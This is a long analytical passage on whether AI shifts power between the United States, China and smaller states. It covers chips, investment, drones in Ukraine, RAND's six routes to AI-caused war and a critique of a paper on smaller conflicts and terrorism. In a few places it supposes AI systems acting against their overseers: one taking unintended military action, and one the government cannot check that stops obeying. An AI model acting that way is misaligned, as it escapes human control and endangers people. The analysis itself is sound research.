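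Chinese chipmakers are far from filling the gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total. If the 10 percent figure excluded all of these chips, China's true share would be about 15 percent using the median estimate and 22 percent using the highest.

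Even a perfect count of the chips in each country would not show who uses them, because a company in Shanghai can rent a data centre in another country. Governments also don't own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The United States also depends on other countries for its lead. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. Epoch AI estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the chip supply. Yet the United States, with seven times China's computing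 power, could not dictate the terms when China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend some of their restrictions on each other.

### Models, money and armies

American companies make the leading closed models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, which are a few months behind. The size of the gap depends on the test. *US vs China*, an anonymous web page that compiles figures from Stanford's index, puts it at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Those figures come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds a clear American lead on tests of reasoning, programming and long tasks. Both can be right, because two models may seem equally good in conversation when only one can finish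 a week's work. A country gains no power from better models until someone uses them.

The gap in investment is far wider. *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, so the real ratio is lower. According to Brookings, four American firms planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three. Investment reflects what people expect AI to be worth. If they expect too much, the country that spent most will lose most, a danger that RAND's commentary on the limits of AI also raises. Some of the expected income has so far appeared in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms.

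Military adoption is the hardest of these to measure, because armies keep their best systems secret and because buying a system is only the first step in adopting it. AI accounts for only about 1 percent of American defence spending. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in computer networks. They conclude that American forces might have to change how they traditionally operate to benefit from AI. Horowitz's theory implies that a large and successful military would make such changes slowly, whatever its budget.

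Governments also need the companies' cooperation. During a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran at the time. Segal contrasts this with China, where the Communist Party firmly controls its technology firms and has a plan for moving civilian technology into the army. Outsiders know little about how well Chinese units use the technology they receive.

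### The case for a large shift

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, possibly overwhelming power, because AI agents turn capital into labour. A country that can run a hundred million capable agents has, in effect, added that many workers without raising or educating them.

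A lead in AI might also widen by itself. If AI systems do much of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems gets the next generation sooner. The gap in ability can then grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months (AISI's estimate for hacking in February 2026), a rival six months behind can handle tasks about 40 percent as long as the leader's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would limit the rival to tasks one sixty-fourth as long. But the rival's systems would also speed up its research, and progress might slow once experiments use all the available chips.

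Economic growth compounds in a similar way. If two economies start out the same size and grow at yearly rates $g_A$ and $g_B$, then after t years economy A is larger than B by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1+g_A}{1+g_B}\right)^t.$$

Suppose B grows at 3 percent a year throughout.

| A's yearly growth | A's size relative to B after 10 years | Years until A is twice as large |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 1.1 | 72 |
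| 5% | 1.2 | 36 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 10.3 | 3 |

An AI boom that adds one or two percentage points to annual economic growth would take a generation or more to reorder the great powers. Growth of 30 percent a year would do so in a few years, but no large economy has ever sustained that rate, and AI would have to automate most physical work as well as office work to make it possible. The result also depends on how long other states take to match the faster growth. If state B reaches state A's growth rate after two years, A keeps a permanent lead of 59 percent when that rate is 30 percent, but only 4 percent when it is 5 percent.

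Weapons could change the balance of power faster than economic growth could. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most contests, for instance by suddenly destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. It might gain this monopoly by making the ocean "transparent" so that it could track submarines, finding every mobile missile launcher, or building an effective missile defence.

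The standard for a safe first strike is very high. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 60 percent, and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. At 99 percent each, the chance rises to about 90 percent. AI would have to be close to perfect at finding submarines before a sane leader would rely on it for a first strike, although a rival might back down in a crisis well before AI became that reliable.

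Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or even missiles aimed at data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a monopoly would be hard to reach, and a dangerous contest between great powers is more likely than a lasting victory for one of them.

### The case for a modest one

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that superior intelligence would win wars easily, even assuming somebody builds an AI as capable as people at every intellectual task. He points out that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable. In the simplest case, an attacker must choose between two roads and the defender can guard only one. A defender who chooses by tossing a coin will stop half the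 attacks, however clever the attacker is. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the usual example of brilliant planning, was a gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

AI's speed may not bring quick victory. In Ukraine, each new weapon has led to a countermeasure, and firepower is so heavy that little survives for long near the front. An army run by AI would still need a constant supply of new machines, so its factories would limit what it could do. This would give the advantage to the state with the most factories, and AI could eventually help to build those.

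Better technology is less likely to overcome the political obstacles Weisiger describes. The United States had far more military power than it needed in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Nuclear states have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

Weisiger and Hendrycks's group disagree most about whether nuclear weapons will stay easier to hide than to find. Weisiger assumes they will, which is the main reason he is confident that great powers will remain safe from one another, but he doesn't examine how well AI might track submarines or mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues list the possibilities without estimating their likelihood. Neither paper settles the question, which matters more to the balance among the great powers than any current figure on chips or investment.

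#### Copying and spreading

Rivals may also catch up by copying before a lead becomes decisive. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese companies keep up largely through "distillation", training a model on the answers of a better one. It attributes the steady lag of a few months since early 2025 to the time each cycle of copying takes. The lag could have other causes, such as published research open to everyone, and the institute is campaigning for tougher measures against China. But if the paper is right, the American lead is less secure than the chip figures suggest, at least until American companies learn to block the copying.

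In Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, the lead in AI also depends on policy. The paper describes one future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and another in which China is close behind. It recommends tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. These measures would hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more basic objection to watching the leaders. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the ranking of powers mainly by spreading across the whole economy. This takes decades, and the country that gains most may not be the one that made the breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because it spread machine tools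 and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the late twentieth century Japan dominated consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry but did not overtake the United States, which trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

Ding's theory implies that the supply of ordinary engineers is a better indicator than the release date of the latest model. It also implies that the shift in power will be slow, though not necessarily small, and that counting breakthroughs can lead analysts to pick the wrong winner. On present evidence, the theory does not clearly favour either the United States or China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds the United States ahead in software and agents and China ahead in physical AI, which includes robots. If factory robots matter more than office agents, the American advantage in computing power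 will overstate America's gains.

The theory is based on three industrial revolutions, and AI could depart from their pattern. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to rebuild the factory and find people who understood them. An AI system is delivered over the internet, can explain how to use it, and may do some of the engineers' work. That would speed up diffusion everywhere, although hospitals, courts and armies would still have to change their rules before they could rely on AI.

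### Small and middle states

Ukraine is the strongest example of a smaller country using cheap technology against a great power. Davis (2025) writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, can make four million drones a year. One Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month, while the entire United States makes 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one in ten hits its target, that is 13 hits, at more than four times the Javelin's range.

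These drones mean that Russia takes extremely heavy losses when it advances. Davis explains that an attacker must gather troops to take a position, but cheap sensors and drones find and destroy any large group long before it arrives. Ukraine has the same problem when it attacks. By the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country, and Ukraine's drone industry had not shown that it could drive Russian forces out. The June 2025 strikes on Russian air bases damaged bombers but did not give Ukraine a way to do so.

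By the definition used here, Ukraine's resistance is a shift of power because Russia cannot make its neighbour do what it wants. But Ukraine stopped the advance on Kyiv in the spring of 2022, before it had a large drone industry, and many of the parts in its drones come from China. Because Russia has adopted the same methods, the industry has mainly kept Ukraine from falling behind a larger enemy. Drones have made the war less uneven, but AI has played a minor part so far.

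Most countries will never build an industry like that and are more likely to benefit from cheap models. Open weights let a health ministry in Ghana or Peru run a capable model on its own servers and adapt it to local languages, and no foreign company can switch it off. Some models have also become cheaper to make. According to Davis, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost a tenth as much to train as the best American models of the time.

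Running these models for a whole country takes chips, electricity and data centres, which most governments must buy or rent from abroad. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Segal warns that technology companies could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are trying to reduce this dependence by controlling more of their own AI supply, but Segal wonders whether even they can succeed.

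How AI changes power between states may depend on how widely its development spreads. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) explores eight scenarios. In one, development is concentrated and the United States pulls ahead of everyone else. In another, development is decentralised and America's rivals gain, especially China. Neither scenario puts a small state on top. A few small or middle-sized countries do have leverage because they control a bottleneck, as Taiwan does in chip manufacturing, but that also makes Taiwan more tempting to attack or blockade.

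Some poorer countries could lose ground economically and become less stable at the same time. The RAND commentary on the limits of AI notes that companies may replace customer-service workers with AI agents, which could cause unemployment and unrest in countries that have specialised in such cheap labour. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in outsourced services. If AI agents replaced them, the money that now pays them might go to American AI firms, and the Philippine government would have to deal with any protests.

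### Six routes to war

War between states is a separate matter from a shift of power, since either can happen without the other. Four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examined how AI might cause one in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their six routes are:

1. AI gives a state a military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
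2. A state attacks early because it fears that a rival is about to gain such an advantage.
3. AI lowers the human and material cost of war, which makes aggression look cheaper.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval at home, and leaders turn to foreign aggression as a distraction.
5. An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
6. AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

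Burdette and colleagues think none of these is likely to cause a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and human oversight can catch some errors.

History partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues on preventive attacks. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so preventive attacks happen when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. This makes an attack on a smaller state's AI project more plausible than a strike on American or Chinese data centres.

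There is little evidence on whether unmanned weapons make leaders more willing to use force. Earlier research suggests they might, but RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect as still unclear.

In the fourth route, instability inside a country leads to conflict outside it, the reverse of the Philippine example. If this happens, a war between states could be partly a result of AI's effects at home, and would count on both sides of the comparison.

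### Has power shifted yet?

There is no clear case of the United States or China using a lead in AI to make the other do something. The United States has pulled further ahead in chips and investment, but China has remained only months behind in models and has its own means of pressure. So far, claims that AI has shifted power between them rely on forecasts.

The best candidate for a shift that has already happened is American leverage over a smaller state, the United Arab Emirates. G42, an AI company with close ties to the Emirati government, wanted American chips and partners. Under pressure from Washington, it sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates have other reasons to stay close to the United States, including its military protection, but the American lead in AI chips plausibly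 gave Washington leverage it would not otherwise have had. That leverage will last only while no other country can supply chips that are nearly as good. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei implies that none will until at least 2028.

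## Risk models and expert assessments

Few researchers have tried to weigh AI's effects inside countries against its effects between them. In the closest attempt, an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues examined whether researchers are right to concentrate on war between great powers. They broke several kinds of catastrophe into steps, then used history and earlier research, not new data, to judge whether AI would make each step more likely.

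Their null hypothesis, the position they set out to test, is that all other conflicts are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than great-power war. The alternative is that those conflicts matter at least a tenth as much. The paper tests this through three narrower hypotheses, namely that smaller conflicts:

1. make a war between great powers more likely;
2. increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism;
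3. increase the expected harm from AI systems that people can no longer control.

In the paper, "smaller conflicts" means all conflicts except great-power war. This includes civil wars and insurgencies, but also wars between small states or between a small state and a great power. The category is therefore much wider than destabilization from within, and some of the paper's best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, which is between two states.

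### Two models of escalation

Model A follows a single conflict as it grows:

$$P(\text{great-power war}\mid\text{smaller conflict})=R_{\text{conflict}}\times R_{\text{inv}}\times R_{\text{esc}}\times(1-R_{\text{de}})$$

The four factors are how often conflicts begin that might attract great powers, the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this leads to a direct confrontation, and the chance that diplomacy fails to contain it. (The left side looks like the risk from one conflict, but the first factor counts conflicts, so the product is really an expected number of great-power wars per year.)

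Suppose 20 such conflicts begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in a fifth of them, 5 percent of those produce a confrontation, and diplomacy fails in 5 percent of confrontations. That gives an average of 0.01 great-power wars a year, or one a century. If crisis management worsens slightly, so that diplomacy fails 10 percent of the time, the average doubles to one every fifty years, just as it would if the number of conflicts doubled.

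These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. For the second factor, the paper cites research in which states acted on 23 to 30 percent of all their alliance obligations, but on about 75 percent of their specific military commitments. The choice between these two measures alone changes the answer by a factor of about three.

Model B covers the way many small conflicts can sour relations between great powers without any one of them escalating:

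$$P(\text{great-power war}\mid\text{smaller conflict})=E_{\text{inst}}\times R_{\text{crisis}}\times R_{c\to g}$$

The last two factors are the usual rate of great-power crises and the chance that a crisis leads to war. E is a multiplier that equals 1 if smaller conflicts make no difference. If great powers have a crisis every two years and one in a hundred leads to war, the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, and an E of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 percent.

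Kempkey and colleagues give two main reasons why the multiplier might exceed 1. Conflicts can make countries change patrons, and a new patron's promises are untested. In the Sahel, for example, juntas expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Wars also let armies develop AI weapons in combat. Ukraine's Avengers software picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage. The paper treats it as close to certain that wars speed up the spread of such systems, but leaves open whether this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to favour the defender.

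### From a proxy war to a great-power war

Sudan shows how the steps of Model A might play out. Its war began inside the country, but at least six foreign states have since supplied one side or the other. Sudan has also offered Russia a naval base on the Red Sea, which would put Russian and American warships close together.

AI could add to the danger at this stage. An autonomous weapon might hit a great power's ship by mistake. Patrons that share AI surveillance with a client get drawn further into its war, and a convincing fake video could persuade one government that another had ordered an attack. Leaders would also have less time to check. But AI could also improve early warning and help governments monitor a ceasefire. Overall, the paper judges this pathway "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of great-power war, possibly by a small amount.

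History is awkward for this argument because none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but that the superpowers managed it, sometimes barely. The two governments could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, could disown what their clients did, and understood what might provoke a nuclear response. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that all of these protections would survive in wars fought with AI.

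Its evidence that the danger was high is mixed. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, but proxy wars did not cause them. A great power's promise to defend an ally failed to deter an adversary in 41.4 percent of 58 cases, but such a failure is still several steps short of two great powers fighting.

The fact that no proxy war led to a direct war between the two superpowers is weak evidence of safety, though. If each of fifty proxy wars had carried a 2 percent chance of superpower war, there would still have been a 36 percent chance that none of them led to one. And at least one proxy war did become a direct war between China and the United States, the two great powers that matter most today. Their troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in a war that the paper itself describes as having begun as a civil conflict.

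Proxies can also keep great powers from confronting each other directly. Russia fought through separatists in eastern Ukraine for eight years without a major confrontation with NATO, and tension rose sharply only when it sent in its own army in 2022. The paper raises this counterargument but doesn't resolve it.

Besides Sudan, its main current examples are the South China Sea and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, both disputes between states. It also describes India and Pakistan as having opposing great-power patrons for the first time, but in the 1971 war the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China supported Pakistan. The great powers stayed out of the fighting.

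### What "likely" means

Kempkey and colleagues express their judgements with the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely or probable" 55 to 75, and "highly likely" 80 to 90. Analysts normally apply the yardstick to events, such as an election result. Kempkey and colleagues use it to state how confident they are that a factor will rise at all, so "highly likely" could describe a rise of 1 percent or of 1,000 percent.

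The escalation judgements also use "somewhat likely", a phrase that isn't on the official yardstick. The paper places it one step below "likely", where the yardstick has "realistic possibility", meaning a less than even chance. Most readers would probably take "somewhat likely" to mean a better than even chance.

In the terrorism model, expected harm is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate and the severity. The table gives the paper's judgement on whether each factor will rise as AI advances.

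| Pathway | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

Fighters learn skills in war zones that a manual or chatbot cannot teach, such as how to keep a drone flying while someone is jamming it. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to HTS, the group that took Damascus in 2024, although this help played only a modest role, according to the same reporting. Several attackers in 2025 used AI while planning their attacks, including the bomber of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, but there is little evidence that AI made any of these attacks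 more effective.

The three factors can also move in opposite directions, and a table that scores each one separately does not show the net effect. For example, if ten skilled plotters each have a 10 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. If AI then encourages forty novices to try, each with a 1 percent chance, attempts rise fivefold and the average success rate falls from 10 to 2.8 percent, but expected successes rise by only 40 percent.

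The paper offers no formula for loss of control because the evidence is too thin. It suggests that a government in a long war might hand intelligence or administrative work to AI systems it cannot properly check. If such a system then stopped obeying, the government would lose control, but not through people's actions, so the case falls outside destabilization from within.

#### Does the paper refute its null hypothesis?

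Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the null hypothesis is "poorly supported" for great-power escalation and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. But the null hypothesis is about size, and nearly all their evidence is about direction. If great-power war accounted for 100 units of risk and everything else for one, the null hypothesis would be true even if all their judgements about direction were right. They acknowledge that they never estimate the risk of great-power war and so can't calculate a ratio, which means the null hypothesis is more fairly described as untested than as poorly supported.

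Every pathway also assumes that smaller states or armed groups will get capable AI. Good open-weight models make it reasonable to assume they will have access, but access does not guarantee effective use. The paper warns that adding the escalation and terrorism arguments together could count the spread of AI twice, because it appears in both.

### Internal wars as a cause of great-power war

Coups can link AI's internal and international effects by changing a country's alliances. The paper's most useful result for the comparison is a second link, through war. If AI leads to more civil wars, and some of them draw in great powers, some of AI's international effects will begin inside a single country. International politics also affects civil wars, since superpowers have often armed rebels.

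Even a tiny chance that an internal war escalates into a great-power war would matter. On average, the internal wars of 2025 each killed at most about 1,000 people in battle. If a great-power war would kill 100 million, a 1 in 100,000 chance of escalation adds 1,000 expected deaths to an internal war, and a 1 in 2,000 chance adds 50,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so anyone who ranks the two dangers by expected deaths is largely guessing at the chance of escalation.

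The link also makes the paper's threshold easier to reach than it sounds. If at least a tenth of the risk of great-power war comes from smaller conflicts that spread, those conflicts are at least a tenth as important as great-power war, even without counting terrorism. Such a share is plausible, given that the First World War grew out of a regional crisis. But it would be odd to count this as support for the view that AI mainly destabilizes states from within, because most of the deaths would occur in a war between great powers.

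### What governments and specialists expect

American intelligence agencies describe AI mainly as a contest between states. The Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), published in March, calls China the most capable competitor and discusses chips, weapons and economic advantage. Its section on AI names no armed group or criminal organization. Elsewhere, it describes al-Qaeda and Islamic State as significantly weaker than at their peaks and expects the most likely terrorist threat in the United States to be lone attackers who already live there. But it also says ransomware gangs are shifting to faster attacks on more victims.

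The assessment focuses on threats to the United States over the next year, so it was not designed to assess whether AI will destabilize Mali or Myanmar over the next ten. Politics may also have influenced what it covers. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the new assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, but that the 2024 edition's discussion of fake content and AI-assisted repression was gone. The Trump administration had dismantled government work against disinformation, so the omission is weak evidence that analysts think the danger has passed.

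The agencies do describe one way local violence could lead to a much larger war. In 2025, a terrorist attack on tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, set off fighting between India and Pakistan. The agencies judge that neither country wants open conflict but that terrorists could still provoke a crisis. An armed group with better drones could bring two nuclear powers to the brink of war without defeating either army.

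Terrorism specialists mostly expect gradual change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Subrahmanian and Daniel Byman (2026) predict that AI will make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier but will not transform terrorism overnight. They also expect AI to strengthen counterterrorism and increase the risks of surveillance. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* reports that the brief describes AI as reinforcing existing trends such as decentralized movements. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point, likewise found limited evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed terrorism.

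In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilful adopters of anything new. A terrorism scholar writing in Asia Times finds the CSIS argument convincing but asks whether al-Qaeda and Islamic State think about AI in the same way. Any such difference matters for forecasts that average across groups, because one group that embraces AI could do more damage than ten that ignore it.

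Others are more alarmed. Ruberry (2026) published *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* in Semafor on the eve of the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The analysts in the report considered the jihadist movement too fractured to repeat such a sophisticated operation, but thought new technology had made the terrorist threat equally dangerous.

*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, gives the best account of how small groups might benefit. An army needs a weapon that can tell a soldier from a farmer, but a terrorist willing to hit roughly the right kind of person or vehicle can use a much cruder system. Free open models running on cheap drones may soon be good enough for that. Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks such attacks are inevitable and will probably come within a few years.

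He wrote most of the essay in late 2024, and he discloses that his company sells safety services to AI firms. He thinks AI-assisted terrorism is coming, but despite that commercial interest he ranks other risks above it, including falling behind rival countries, helping would-be autocrats, AI systems that act on their own, and new biological weapons.

AI might also provoke violence by people who don't use it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* points out that people have attacked the owners and machinery of earlier technologies when they blamed those technologies for concentrated harm and saw no legal remedy. It treats two incidents in April 2026 as signs that such attacks may be starting again. Restrictions on AI models would not address this kind of unrest, and rapid job losses could make it worse.

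### A forecast from 2021

*Democratizing Harm* (Kreps 2021), a Brookings report, predicted that cheap commercial AI would help armed groups, hackers and drug traffickers in three areas. Five years later, the results are mixed.

| Area | What Kreps expected | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | More use by armed groups, with growing autonomy | Use spread widely, but people still fly nearly all of them |
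| Hacking | AI that finds weaknesses and helps extortionists | Criminals have done both |
| Disinformation | Convincing fake text and video on a large scale | The material is common, but its effect on events is unproven |

Kreps's drone forecast looks right so far about the number of attacks and where they occur. She cited a count of 440 armed-drone attacks by non-state groups up to 2020, of which 433 were in the Middle East and North Africa. Colombia's defence ministry, using a different method, counted 333 in that country alone in 2025. But Kreps also called the spread of AI-enabled autonomy to such groups "almost inevitable", and so far states have led in using it. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that let a group of drones coordinate a strike after a person had chosen the target. Kreps imagined cartels using self-guided drones to hunt border agents, but no cartel is known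 to have done so.

Her nearest precedent was a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. The UN report did not make clear whether it had. The forces using the drone belonged to the internationally recognised government and had Turkey's help.

Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, a follow-up for a 2022 series, named disinformation as the area where AI could add most to existing harm. The evidence so far is stronger for hacking, because investigators can identify the victims and what they lost. Kreps was right about hacking before ChatGPT existed. Her broader prediction, that AI would upset the balance between states and armed groups on the battlefield, has not come true yet, but she gave no date for it, so it can't be judged wrong.

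### How far to trust the experts

No published survey seems to have asked experts whether AI will destabilize countries from within more than it shifts power between them. The closest is a 2021 United Nations survey, which Kempkey and colleagues cite as a sign of consensus. Of 27 experts, 44 percent thought malicious use of AI for terrorism was "very likely", 56 percent thought it "somewhat likely", and none thought it unlikely. Even one AI-made recruitment poster would count as such use, so these answers don't show whether the experts expected it to destabilize states.

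Agreement among the specialists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they belong to a small field and study the same few cases. For example, Fishman was once research director of the West Point centre that publishes CTC Sentinel, and Clara Broekaert, who warns against exaggerating extremists' skill, co-wrote the article on AI-assisted plots that Kempkey's group uses.

Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI and to overestimate the terrorists who might misuse it. AI's hacking ability, for instance, twice improved faster than Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, the September 11 attacks left American officials preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. In the two decades after the invasion of Iraq, terrorists produced only fairly crude ones.

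These errors can offset each other and go unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster expects a dangerous ability in four years and thinks armed groups will need two more years to use it. If the ability arrives in two years and the groups need five more, the six-year forecast is off by only one year, even though both of its parts were badly wrong. The next forecast made with the same method might be much worse.

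Terrorism specialists are therefore more useful on how groups choose tools than on what AI will be able to do in 2029. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and says the group was adopting it in earnest three years later. If that delay is typical, models that anyone could download in 2026 will start to matter in attacks in about 2029, well beyond the one year that the American threat assessment covers.
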